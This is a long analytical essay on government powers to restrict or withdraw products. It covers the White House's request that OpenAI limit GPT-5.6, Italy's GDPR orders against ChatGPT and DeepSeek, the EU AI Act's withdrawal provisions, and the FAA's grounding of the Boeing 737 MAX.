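Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners before any wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. On June 24 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. The next day Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to the technology news site The Information.

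OpenAI opened the preview to about 20 organisations on June 26, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The company's public account of the approvals was milder than Altman's memo. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said only that the company had told the government which partners were participating. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI described the process as sharing names with the government and getting feedback. The memo and the public account describe the same process in practice if OpenAI never admitted a customer over an official's objection, and no report says that it did.

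Officials published no criteria for choosing customers. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, the limited release was meant to let US intelligence agencies identify threats before hostile governments and criminals could get the model.

The concern was the model's general ability, whereas with Fable 5 someone claimed to have found a particular flaw. A source in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) said that OpenAI and the administration both saw the model's ability as "on par" with that of Mythos. OpenAI's own tests were less alarming. Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, found bugs and some building blocks of an attack in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI conceded that such tests cannot capture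 every way someone might use a model or combine it with other tools.

The limit also covered the two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI described Terra's performance as competitive with GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, so holding Terra back probably prevented little harm. But OpenAI reported strong gains in cyber capabilities for all three models, which may be why none of them went straight to the public. It is unclear whether officials asked for all three to be limited or OpenAI chose to launch them together.

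OpenAI complied but wrote in a post that this kind of government access process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders. It called the preview a short-term step and the strongest path to broader availability. It seems unlikely that the limit was even partly OpenAI's idea, although the company cited the uncertainty in its tests as a reason for a phased release in the same post. The Center for American Progress quotes a post on X in which Altman announced "Bad news" and said that OpenAI had been planning an open launch.

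The White House cleared the wider launch after technical testing and talks with OpenAI's executives, according to an Axios report cited in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026). GPT-5.6 reached the public on July 9, which was 13 days after the preview began and close to the "couple of weeks" Altman had predicted in his memo.

### Who chooses the customers for new models?

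On July 17 CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the administration had begun to dictate which companies could use the newest models. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen the members of their own cybersecurity programmes, Glasswing and Daybreak. One of CNBC's anonymous sources said the government would have to explicitly approve the partners in future rollouts. CNBC also reported that a new clearinghouse called Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of approving access.

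A White House official denied that the government approves releases. The official said that meetings and tests were voluntary and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies."

The denial is legally accurate, since no statute or order required OpenAI to wait. But it doesn't describe the events of June very well, when OpenAI changed its launch plan because officials asked and widened access once officials agreed. If CNBC's sources are right about Gold Eagle, officials have also gone beyond the executive order. The order provides for a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and patching software vulnerabilities. Under the order's voluntary framework, developers and officials choose early partners together.

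Some of Trump's allies disliked the policy. David Sacks, who had defended the Fable 5 order, warned in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) against departing from a pro-innovation strategy. His argument looked stronger after the Chinese developer Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on July 17. CNBC described the model as having largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. If CNBC is right, the limit on GPT-5.6 gave defenders a few extra weeks at most.

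In October Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a vice chair of the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, said in an interview for The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate* that companies that refused to cooperate could face export controls. Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, reports that Michael was asked whether such controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line, and said they were. As an example, he said Anthropic had refused to pull back a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours.

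Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department later told Congress that the Fable 5 order was based on a risk evaluation, but two hours left little time for one. Officials could have finished the evaluation before they called Anthropic, though then they would have decided how serious the flaw was before hearing the company's answer.

### Does a request work as an order?

A company that expects an order if it refuses a request has good reason to treat the request as binding. The Center for American Progress makes this argument about OpenAI, which had watched Anthropic lose two products two weeks earlier. Officials then get the effect of an order without having to name a statute, state their evidence, or set a condition for ending the restriction. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic gave few reasons, but lawyers could at least check the provisions he cited. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC)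 asked banks by letter to pause crypto activities, but no text of the request to OpenAI is public.

The missing record matters to other companies too. Critics whom Roytburg and Nolan cite fear that, without criteria or an appeal, officials could let some developers into the market sooner than others. After the Fable 5 order, Hoefer (2026) warned in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that one-off decisions accumulate into a de facto rule that nobody debated. Requests seem worse, because the next developer can't read the earlier ones. Michael promised in November to publish all the laws and regulations that apply to AI developers, according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. Such a list would help with orders but might not cover requests, which don't have to rest on any law.

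Independent testing could partly make up for the lack of formal reasons, since a company could at least trust that a technical body had found a real danger. That independence became harder to assume in November, because staff at CAISSI, a Commerce Department centre for AI safety, had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

The claim that OpenAI gave in to a threat is the weak point in the argument. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the Fable 5 order. Anthropic had also limited an earlier Mythos model to selected partners in April, so OpenAI may have found a short preview tolerable even without a threat. Both the threat and this willingness could explain the decision, and OpenAI had little reason to say publicly that it felt threatened.

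### The law on official coercion

US courts have dealt with threats disguised as requests, mostly in cases about speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission with no power to ban books sent distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. It asked for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited to ask what they had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed books, and the publishers sued. The Supreme Court ruled for the publishers because people do not lightly ignore "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution, and because the commission gave no hearing and provided for no court review.

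In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that Maria Vullo, then New York's financial regulator, had offered to be lenient about an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise and persuade, but they may not use their power to coerce a private company into punishing or suppressing someone else's speech. The Court drew on four factors that lower courts use to distinguish persuasion from coercion: the official's words and tone, whether the official has regulatory authority, whether the listener perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences.

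On these factors, the GPT-5.6 request is a close case. The two White House offices that made it do not issue export controls, but Lutnick does, and he spoke to Altman 12 days after imposing them on Anthropic. Altman plainly disliked the limit, but that doesn't prove he felt threatened. No official is reported to have warned OpenAI of consequences in June. The clearest threats came from Kessler in July and Michael in October, after GPT-5.6 was on general sale, so they would be stronger evidence in a dispute over the next request.

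OpenAI would have a harder time showing that officials suppressed speech. The First Amendment does not bar all pressure on companies, and officials wanted to limit a tool for attacking computers, not a viewpoint. *Bantam Books* helps OpenAI more than *Vullo* does, because in *Bantam Books* the Court objected to a system for holding back publications without fair procedures. OpenAI would still have to persuade a court that releasing a model is protected expression, or that the model's answers are. The Supreme Court has not decided either question.

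Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon fits this body of law better. EFF, a digital-rights group, argues that the earlier sanctions were retaliation for the company's public stand on military uses of its models. OpenAI could make a similar claim if officials tied a release to what its staff say. Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) reports a Pentagon official's public attacks on an OpenAI executive's views on regulation. *Vullo* allows such criticism as long as officials don't make OpenAI's next release depend on his silence.

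Even if a legal claim is good, no one may be willing to bring it. OpenAI wanted a quick release and had no interest in suing the people who could speed it up. An excluded customer could try, as the publishers did in *Bantam Books*, but *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) requires plaintiffs to trace their injury to officials rather than to the company's own choice. OpenAI's statement that it acted at the government's request would help the customer show this, although a 13-day limit would probably end before a judge ruled. The Administrative Procedure Act would rarely help, because it covers only final agency action.

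### The case for asking

A request also has advantages. Officials can make one before a launch, while they are still testing the model, and don't need to stretch an export statute to cover a chatbot. Companies can negotiate the terms, and can refuse, as the drug maker Sarepta at first did when the FDA asked it to stop shipping a gene therapy. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, nobody lost a product they were already using, and about 20 organisations could start work with it at once. Officials had no order to rescind when the limit ended.

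Some of this comes from timing, however, since an order issued before the launch of Fable 5 would also have spared existing customers. A narrow restriction can also be formal. Lutnick's June 26 letter on Mythos 5 was similarly narrow and named the permitted organisations. Officials could put a request in writing just as quickly, with a reason and an end date, and keep any classified details in an annex.

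## Italy's order against ChatGPT and the EU's power to withdraw models

On March 30, 2023, more than three years before the White House's request, Italy's data protection authority formally ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on how organisations collect and use information about identifiable people. OpenAI had already launched its chatbot ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, so the order amounted to a withdrawal in one country.

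### The urgent order of March 2023

Ten days before the order, OpenAI had suffered a breach involving users' personal data and chat queries. The Garante began an urgent investigation and, according to Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, made four findings:

- OpenAI gave no privacy information to users or to the other people whose data it had collected.
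- It had no proper legal basis, such as consent, for collecting personal data to train its algorithms.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, so OpenAI was processing inaccurate data.
- OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13, who could therefore receive unsuitable answers.

The Garante tied these findings to five articles of the GDPR. It acted under Article 58(2)(f), which lets a data protection authority impose a temporary or definitive limit on data processing, including a ban. This power covers processing, not products, but ChatGPT has to process what people type to answer them, so OpenAI blocked users in Italy. Altman said the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023).

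The order's literal wording also covered Italians whom users abroad asked ChatGPT about, and blocking Italian users did not protect these people. The Garante did not object to this in its next decision, so it was probably satisfied with stopping the service in Italy.

Pasquale Stanzione, the Garante's president, issued the order alone. He relied on an internal rule for urgent cases, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), and the four-member board ratified his decision on April 8. In a message that Benedetto (2023) quoted on a mailing list, the Italian lawyer Carlo Blengino objected that the order did not explain why the matter was so urgent. His objection seems fair, because the breach was recent but was not among the four findings, and the other problems dated from ChatGPT's launch four months earlier. The Garante could have argued that ChatGPT's audience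 was growing quickly, so any delay would affect more people, including children, but it didn't say so in the order.

The Garante named the violations it suspected and the provisions they broke, so OpenAI had far more to respond to than Anthropic did after Lutnick's letter of June 2026.

### The conditions for switching ChatGPT back on

OpenAI offered to meet the Garante on April 3, and its managers spoke to the board by videoconference two days later. The company then promised to cooperate and asked the regulator to lift the order. On April 11 the board replied with nine measures, which it set out in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to complete seven of them by April 30:

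- It had to publish a notice explaining how and why it processed people's data for training, and show a privacy notice to Italian users before they signed up or when they first returned (two measures).
- It had to give people, including non-users, online tools to object to the use of their data and to have false information about them corrected. If correction was technically impossible, OpenAI had to erase the data (three measures).
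- It could no longer justify training on users' data by pointing to its contract with them. It had to rely on their consent or on "legitimate interest", which allows processing without consent as long as people's own rights and interests do not outweigh the company's (one measure).
- It had to ask everyone connecting from Italy for their age and turn away those who gave an age under 18 (one measure).

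OpenAI could complete the other two measures after ChatGPT was back. By May 15 it had to run a public information campaign in the Italian media, with content agreed with the Garante, and by May 31 it had to submit a plan for verifying ages properly. The board suspended its March order, effective once OpenAI met the first seven conditions. Garante Privacy's press release *ChatGPT* (2023) explained that the urgency would then be over.

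The conditions for lifting the order were unusually clear. OpenAI knew what it had to do and by when, and it could do nearly all of it by changing its website and sign-up process, without retraining a model. The Garante didn't require ChatGPT to stop making mistakes about people, which no developer could have promised.

But the conditions were easy to meet partly because they did not resolve the hardest questions. The condition on legal basis covered only the data of ChatGPT's users, and did not settle whether OpenAI could lawfully train on data about everyone else, which was arguably the most serious of the four findings. A child could also pass the age check by entering a false age. The Garante left these matters to its continuing investigation and to the later age-verification plan.

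OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy on April 28, 29 days after the order. A company spokesman said it had "met or clarified" the issues, according to ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023). In a statement quoted by ANSA (2023), the Garante noted that OpenAI had extended some of the new information and rights to people outside Italy, and in some cases outside Europe. The Cross-Border Data Forum sees this as the order's main achievement, because within weeks it changed a product that hundreds of millions of people used.

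### The fine and the Court of Rome

On November 2, 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign. It alleged that OpenAI had failed to report the March 2023 breach to it, had not identified a legal basis before it began training, and had inadequate transparency and age checks. It also alleged that OpenAI had never carried out the earlier campaign, due in May 2023. OpenAI disputed all of this. If the Garante was right about the earlier campaign, OpenAI met the conditions for restoring ChatGPT by their deadline but neglected one that fell due afterwards, when the regulator had less leverage.

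OpenAI appealed, and in March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On March 18, 2026, Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision because the Garante no longer had the authority to make it.

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the authority of the country where it has its main establishment. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and the Irish authority formally recognised it as OpenAI's EU establishment on February 15, 2024. The Garante had already opened proceedings against the company on January 26. It argued that it could still punish violations that had ended by February 15, and it sent Ireland only the files on violations it considered ongoing.

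The judge, Damiana Colla, rejected this distinction. She relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. According to the opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority if the company establishes itself in the EU before a final decision. The Garante pointed out that the opinion described its subject as "mainly" continuing violations. Colla answered that "mainly" does not mean "only". She added that the Garante's approach would require a court to examine the merits of each violation before it knew which authority was competent. Other national authorities had already sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

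*Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the judgment, finds this reasoning unpersuasive. It describes the fine as the only GDPR fine ever imposed for the launch of a generative AI product, and warns of an enforcement gap after launch. A company could launch from abroad, deal with national regulators for a year or so, and open an EU office before any of them reached a decision. On Colla's reading, the lead authority inherits the case, so the violations go unpunished only if that authority doesn't pursue them. The gap is a real worry, but it concerns punishment more than emergency orders.

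The judgment doesn't affect the order of March 2023, because OpenAI had no lead authority then. Even when a company has a lead authority, Article 66 of the GDPR lets another authority take urgent provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months. Italy could therefore block a chatbot again, but it would need other authorities to cooperate if the block were to last longer. Colla did not rule on OpenAI's other objections, so the judgment leaves open whether the company had broken the law. She was also not asked to decide whether the emergency order was lawful. OpenAI had 60 days to challenge that order in court, but it restored ChatGPT in Italy after about 30 days.

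### DeepSeek's refusal

The same GDPR power worked less well against the Chinese developer DeepSeek. On January 28, 2025, the Garante asked two DeepSeek companies how their chatbot handled personal data. They answered that they had not entered the Italian market, had removed their app from Italian app stores, and were not subject to the GDPR. In a press release, *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), the Garante called this reply "entirely unsatisfactory". Its staff had found that registered users in Italy could still reach the chatbot through DeepSeek's website.

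On January 30 the board ordered a "definitive" limit on DeepSeek's processing of Italian users' data. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) lists among its reasons a privacy policy only in English, the storage of data in China without the safeguards the GDPR requires, and the lack of a representative in the EU. This time the Garante set no conditions for lifting the order, and the Cross-Border Data Forum describes the ban as continuing. OpenAI had wanted its Italian users back and offered to cooperate within days, but DeepSeek offered the regulator nothing to negotiate over. DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, so Italians could still run their own copies.

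### How the AI Act leads from evaluation to withdrawal

Under the GDPR, a data protection authority can stop an AI service only for how it handles personal data, not because its model is good at cyberattacks. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, fills this gap by giving the European Commission powers over general-purpose models themselves. According to the Commission's guidance, the Act applies to anyone who places such a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A provider in DeepSeek's position would therefore have little basis for denying that it is subject to the Act, although the Commission might still struggle to enforce it.

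All providers of these models must meet documentation and copyright requirements under Article 53, and those outside the EU must appoint a representative under Article 54. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk. The Act's definition, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers dangers that are specific to the most capable models and can spread at scale and significantly affect the EU, for example by harming public health or security.

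The Commission's AI Office supervises the providers and normally starts by asking for information. Under Article 92, it can then evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It can do so if the information it has gathered isn't enough to judge whether the provider is complying, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks, in particular after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the evaluation. It can ask for access through an API or other technical means, including source code, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 92*.

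Access to a model matters because its developer can choose to show a regulator only favourable tests. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats access as the most significant part of Article 92 because providers who refuse it face fines. The European Commission set out the detailed procedure in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reported that a draft listed model weights and hosting infrastructure among the things the Commission could ask to see.

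The next step is a request under Article 93. "Where necessary and appropriate", according to the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may ask a provider:

- to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level;
- to restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

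For AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal as keeping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall as disabling a system or getting it back from those who already use it. An order like the one on Fable 5 or ChatGPT would probably count as a recall under these definitions.

Under Article 93, the Commission needs an evaluation and a serious concern before it can ask for mitigation, but the article mentions neither condition for a withdrawal or recall, even though these are more drastic measures. The Commission could argue that this lets it act quickly in an emergency. A provider would reply that a withdrawal cannot be "necessary and appropriate" unless someone has shown a serious risk that milder steps would not reduce. The provider probably has the better argument, because EU law generally requires officials to choose the least restrictive measure that works.

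Before making a request, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If a provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The provider then keeps its model on the market and knows what it must do. However, the dialogue is optional, and Article 93 does not specify what a provider would have to show to end a restriction. The Garante's list of conditions gave OpenAI better guidance than Article 93 would give a provider.

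### Fines and review by the courts

Although Article 93 describes the Commission as requesting measures, Article 101 lets it fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with them, or that refuses access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A very rich developer might still decide to pay the fine and keep selling its model.

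Article 94 also gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's rules on unsafe products, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* sets out. Under those rules, officials must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before they impose it. In an urgent case they can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The Commission must also send a provider its preliminary findings before fining it.

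The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Challenging the request itself may be harder, because companies can ask the EU courts to annul only acts with binding legal effects, and the Commission might argue that a request has none. That argument would be hard to defend, since ignoring the request can lead to a fine of 3% of turnover. A lawsuit would not automatically suspend the measure. The provider would have to ask for interim relief and show, among other things, that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm.

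The Commission has had these powers since August 2, 2026, the start date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. There is no public record of it using any of them, whether to evaluate a model, ask a provider to withdraw one or impose a fine. It may have begun talks with a provider privately, since Article 93 does not require it to announce a structured dialogue.

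## The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX and of the DC-10

A grounding is an order that forbids an aircraft type to fly. Aviation authorities have issued such orders for decades, whereas the European Commission's power to withdraw AI models is new. This history helps explain why some proposals for an AI regulator are modeled on the FAA. A grounding stops airlines from using aircraft they already own, so it resembles a withdrawal more than a release freeze.

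The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months from March 2019, after two crashes killed 346 people. In 1979 it grounded the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 for five weeks after a single crash. In both cases it tried smaller measures first, then grounded the planes before investigators had fully established the cause.

### How MCAS failed

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with the Airbus A320neo, which burned less fuel than the existing 737. The MAX's more efficient engines were larger, so Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher on the wings. In certain manoeuvres this made the aircraft more likely to stall, meaning the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down automatically when a sensor showed this angle was too steep.

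The MCAS software relied on a single sensor. One falsely high reading could trigger the software more than once, making the nose dip repeatedly, as Tatel (2023) explains in *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc., and Paul Hudson v. Federal Aviation Administration*, a court opinion on documents from the grounding. On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed into the sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157.

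The FAA had approved the aircraft on the basis of a false description of its MCAS software. Boeing had told the agency that MCAS could activate only in a rare high-speed turn, so pilots needed no special training for it. A Boeing employee then realised that it also activated at ordinary flight speeds, but the company did not correct its statement to the FAA. Pilots' manuals and training materials did not mention MCAS. Boeing admitted all this in a 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors.

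### The risk estimate after the first crash

Eight days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive, a binding instruction to deal with an unsafe condition in an aircraft type. It restated the procedure for pilots to follow if the stabiliser, the part of the tail that MCAS moves, moved without their command. The FAA had already decided that Boeing would have to redesign MCAS as the permanent fix.

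In December 2018 FAA staff estimated that if MCAS was left unchanged, even with the reminder in force, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes over 30 years, killing over 2,900 people (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, 2020). A review board in the FAA's Seattle office considered the estimate on December 11. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing prepared new software, which the agency expected to be ready by July 2019.

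The committee's staff averaged the estimate out to one crash every two years. That average overstates the risk in the months before the fix, because only a few hundred of the 4,800 aircraft had been built. If each aircraft carried the same risk in every year of service, the estimate implied very roughly a 2% to 4% chance that another MAX would crash before July. The lower figure makes the decision easier to understand, but it is still a high risk for a regulator to accept when it knows about the fault and a crash would probably kill everyone on board.

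The estimate was also optimistic in assuming that 99 pilots in 100 would respond correctly when MCAS activated by mistake. If ten in 100 failed instead of one, the expected number of crashes would rise about tenfold. Boeing had some evidence, from a single simulator session in 2012, that pilots might do worse. One of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond, whereas FAA guidance assumes four, and he described the result as catastrophic. The committee found no record that Boeing ever told the FAA about it.

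FAA officials later gave different explanations for keeping the MAX in service. Steve Dickson, who became the agency's head in 2019, told the committee that the FAA had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash, but wrote in a follow-up answer that it had known a faulty sensor had set off MCAS. When committee staff put it to Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, that the agency had decided the changes could wait, he answered, "Yes, we did." He said that pilots "are part of the system" and that the FAA relies on them to do certain things. But the Lion Air pilots had to respond to software that Boeing had left out of their manuals, as an official of the American Airlines pilots' union complained to Boeing a month after the crash.

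Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAXs between the two crashes, bringing the fleet to 387. In February 2019 FAA officials described the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off". A draft internal FAA review of MCAS that month found that Boeing had broken no rules.

Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* notes that the committee's Republicans called it "partisan". That criticism fits the report's language, such as its claim that officials "gamble[d]" with public safety, better than its risk estimate, which comes from FAA documents.

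### The FAA's refusal and its order of March 13

On March 11, the day after the Ethiopian Airlines crash, the FAA sent aviation authorities worldwide a notice, *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019). The FAA acknowledged that outside reports were comparing the two crashes but said it had no data from which to draw conclusions. By the next day, China, Australia, Singapore, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded the MAX, as had the European Union's aviation regulator.

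That evening Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting head, said the agency's review showed "no systemic performance issues" and gave no basis for a grounding. He added that no other authority had supplied data that would justify one.

Elwell wanted evidence of a fault before grounding the aircraft, while the other regulators would not let it fly until they had an explanation for the crashes. Their position looks stronger, because two nearly new aircraft of the same type had crashed within five months, both shortly after take-off. The FAA also had more information than they did, since its own staff had predicted further crashes three months earlier. The committee could not establish which senior officials had seen the prediction, because the FAA declined to say.

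Boeing supplied the evidence that led the FAA to change its position. On the morning of March 13, its staff called Bahrami and showed him the flight paths of the two aircraft laid over each other. They also told him that investigators in Ethiopia had found a flap actuator in the wreckage. This device moves the flaps, the wing panels that pilots extend for take-off and then retract. It was in the retracted position, and MCAS activates only when the flaps are retracted. Bahrami went to Elwell's office and told him, "we need to ground the fleet."

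The FAA announced the grounding at 3 p.m. The full text of the order is in the FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019). Elwell relied mainly on 49 U.S.C. 46105(c), which lets the head of the FAA issue orders that take effect immediately when an air safety emergency requires them. He found only "some similarities" that warranted looking into "the possibility of a shared cause", and did not claim to know why the aircraft had crashed. The FAA could therefore ground every MAX in the country on a suspicion, as long as it described the suspicion and the facts behind it.

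The order was broad but allowed some flights. Aircraft already in the air could finish their flights, airlines could get permits to move empty aircraft for storage or repair, and Boeing could test design changes in flight. An airline that disobeyed could lose its operating certificate. Anyone with a substantial interest in the order had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it.

The weakest part of the order was its lifting condition. The ban would last until the head of the FAA decided it was "no longer necessary" to deal with an emergency, and the order did not specify what Boeing had to fix. The statute partly makes up for this by requiring the FAA to begin a proceeding on the emergency immediately, and that proceeding eventually produced a list of repairs. Elwell could hardly have written the list on March 13, because he didn't yet know the cause.

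Boeing accepted the grounding. According to AVweb's *U.S. Grounds 737 MAX*, the company recommended suspending the whole fleet worldwide out of "an abundance of caution", while insisting that it was confident in the aircraft's safety. A legal victory in the United States would have helped Boeing little, because so many other countries were already refusing to let the MAX fly. The FAA had last grounded a new aircraft type in 2013, when batteries caught fire on the Boeing 787, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019).

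### Control over each new aircraft

The order stopped airlines from flying the MAX but did not stop Boeing from building it. By November 2020 Boeing had about 450 finished aircraft it could not deliver, according to Business Traveler USA's *FAA Lifts Ban on 737 Max* (2020).

Every new aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate before an airline can fly it. The FAA had let Boeing's staff issue these certificates on its behalf, but in November 2019 it announced that its own inspectors would issue them for every new MAX. This was the closest the FAA came to a freeze on new releases, because no new MAX could enter service until a government inspector had approved that particular aircraft.

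The measure was partly firm-based, since it reflected doubts about Boeing's controls as well as about MCAS. Those doubts proved justified in February 2020, when Boeing discovered rags, tools and other debris in the fuel tanks of stored aircraft. It eventually found debris in the tanks or other interior spaces of about half of the roughly 400 undelivered aircraft it inspected. The FAA kept control of the certificates long after the grounding ended, and began returning some of the work to Boeing only in September 2025.

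Inspecting every unit makes sense for aircraft because a factory can make mistakes when building a good design. Copies of an AI model are identical, so the nearest equivalent would be a regulator checking each new version of the model or its safeguards.

### What Boeing had to fix

In November 2018 a Boeing official had told the American Airlines pilots' union that the software changes might take "six weeks-ish". The FAA formally proposed its conditions for ending the grounding on August 6, 2020, almost 17 months after the order, and gave the public 45 days to comment. It issued the final version as an airworthiness directive on November 18. Before a MAX could carry passengers again, the directive required its operator:

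- to install new flight-control software, which compares the readings of two sensors, lets MCAS activate only once each time the angle gets too high, and limits how far it can push the nose down;
- to install new display software, so that pilots receive an alert when the two sensors disagree;
- to add new and revised emergency procedures to the flight manual;
- to move wiring connected with the stabiliser;
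- to test the sensors and make a test flight.

The FAA also set minimum pilot training in a separate report, which the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2020) lists among the final steps.

Some of these requirements had nothing to do with the crashes. Engineers had found that bundles of wires lay too close together in about a dozen places. An electrical fault there could, in a remote case, leave the pilots unable to control the stabiliser. Boeing asked to leave the wires where they were, and the FAA refused. In April 2020 Boeing also announced that it had to correct a software fault, unrelated to MCAS, that could move the stabiliser without a command from the pilots.

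A grounding for one fault can therefore last longer because of others. This is reasonable up to a point, as a regulator can't ignore a new danger just because it was looking for a different one. But it makes the length of a grounding hard to predict and gives the manufacturer a reason not to look too closely at the aircraft until it is back in service.

The FAA rescinded its order on the day it issued the directive. According to the FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020), the order ended immediately for new aircraft built to the corrected design and for foreign-registered aircraft. It ended for the existing US fleet two days later, when the directive took effect and replaced it. Airlines could then return aircraft to service one at a time, as they finished the work on each.

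Two panels that included outside experts had reviewed parts of the process. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, with members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, studied how the FAA had approved the MAX. It reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known something about MCAS, but Boeing had given the information in fragments to separate groups of officials, which made it hard for any of them to see what the system could do. The second panel reviewed Boeing's redesign, and its specialists, from NASA, the US Air Force and elsewhere, had not worked on the original approval. Neither panel could keep the aircraft grounded, because only the FAA could decide to lift the order.

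Dickson announced that he had "100 percent confidence" in the aircraft. Victims' families and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader disagreed and criticised the FAA's review and the agency's close ties with Boeing, according to FLYING's *FAA Approves 737 Max Service*.

### Europe, Canada and China decide for themselves

The FAA notified other countries' authorities of its decision the same day. Before the crashes, many of them would have accepted the FAA's decision on an American aircraft with only limited checks. This time several decided for themselves, at different times and with slightly different conditions.

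Canada let the MAX fly again on January 20, 2021, and the European Union followed a week later. Both allowed pilots to disable the "stick shaker", a loud vibrating stall warning, if a faulty sensor had set it off, because the warning could distract them in an emergency. The European regulator also temporarily barred pilots from using the autopilot for certain high-precision landings. China's regulator approved the changes to the aircraft in December 2021, but Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on the MAX again until January 2023.

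The Canadian and European conditions added little to the FAA's list. This is fairly good evidence that the redesign was sound, since both authorities had just seen the FAA make a serious mistake and had good reason to look for another. China's delay is harder to interpret because it may reflect poor relations with the United States and low air travel during the pandemic, as well as doubts about the aircraft.

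Because regulators decided separately, the FAA's approval did not reopen the whole market to Boeing. The separate decisions also gave passengers some protection against one regulator's error, both in March 2019, when other countries grounded the MAX before the FAA did, and in the months after November 2020, when they took longer to let it fly again.

### The lawsuit over Boeing's documents

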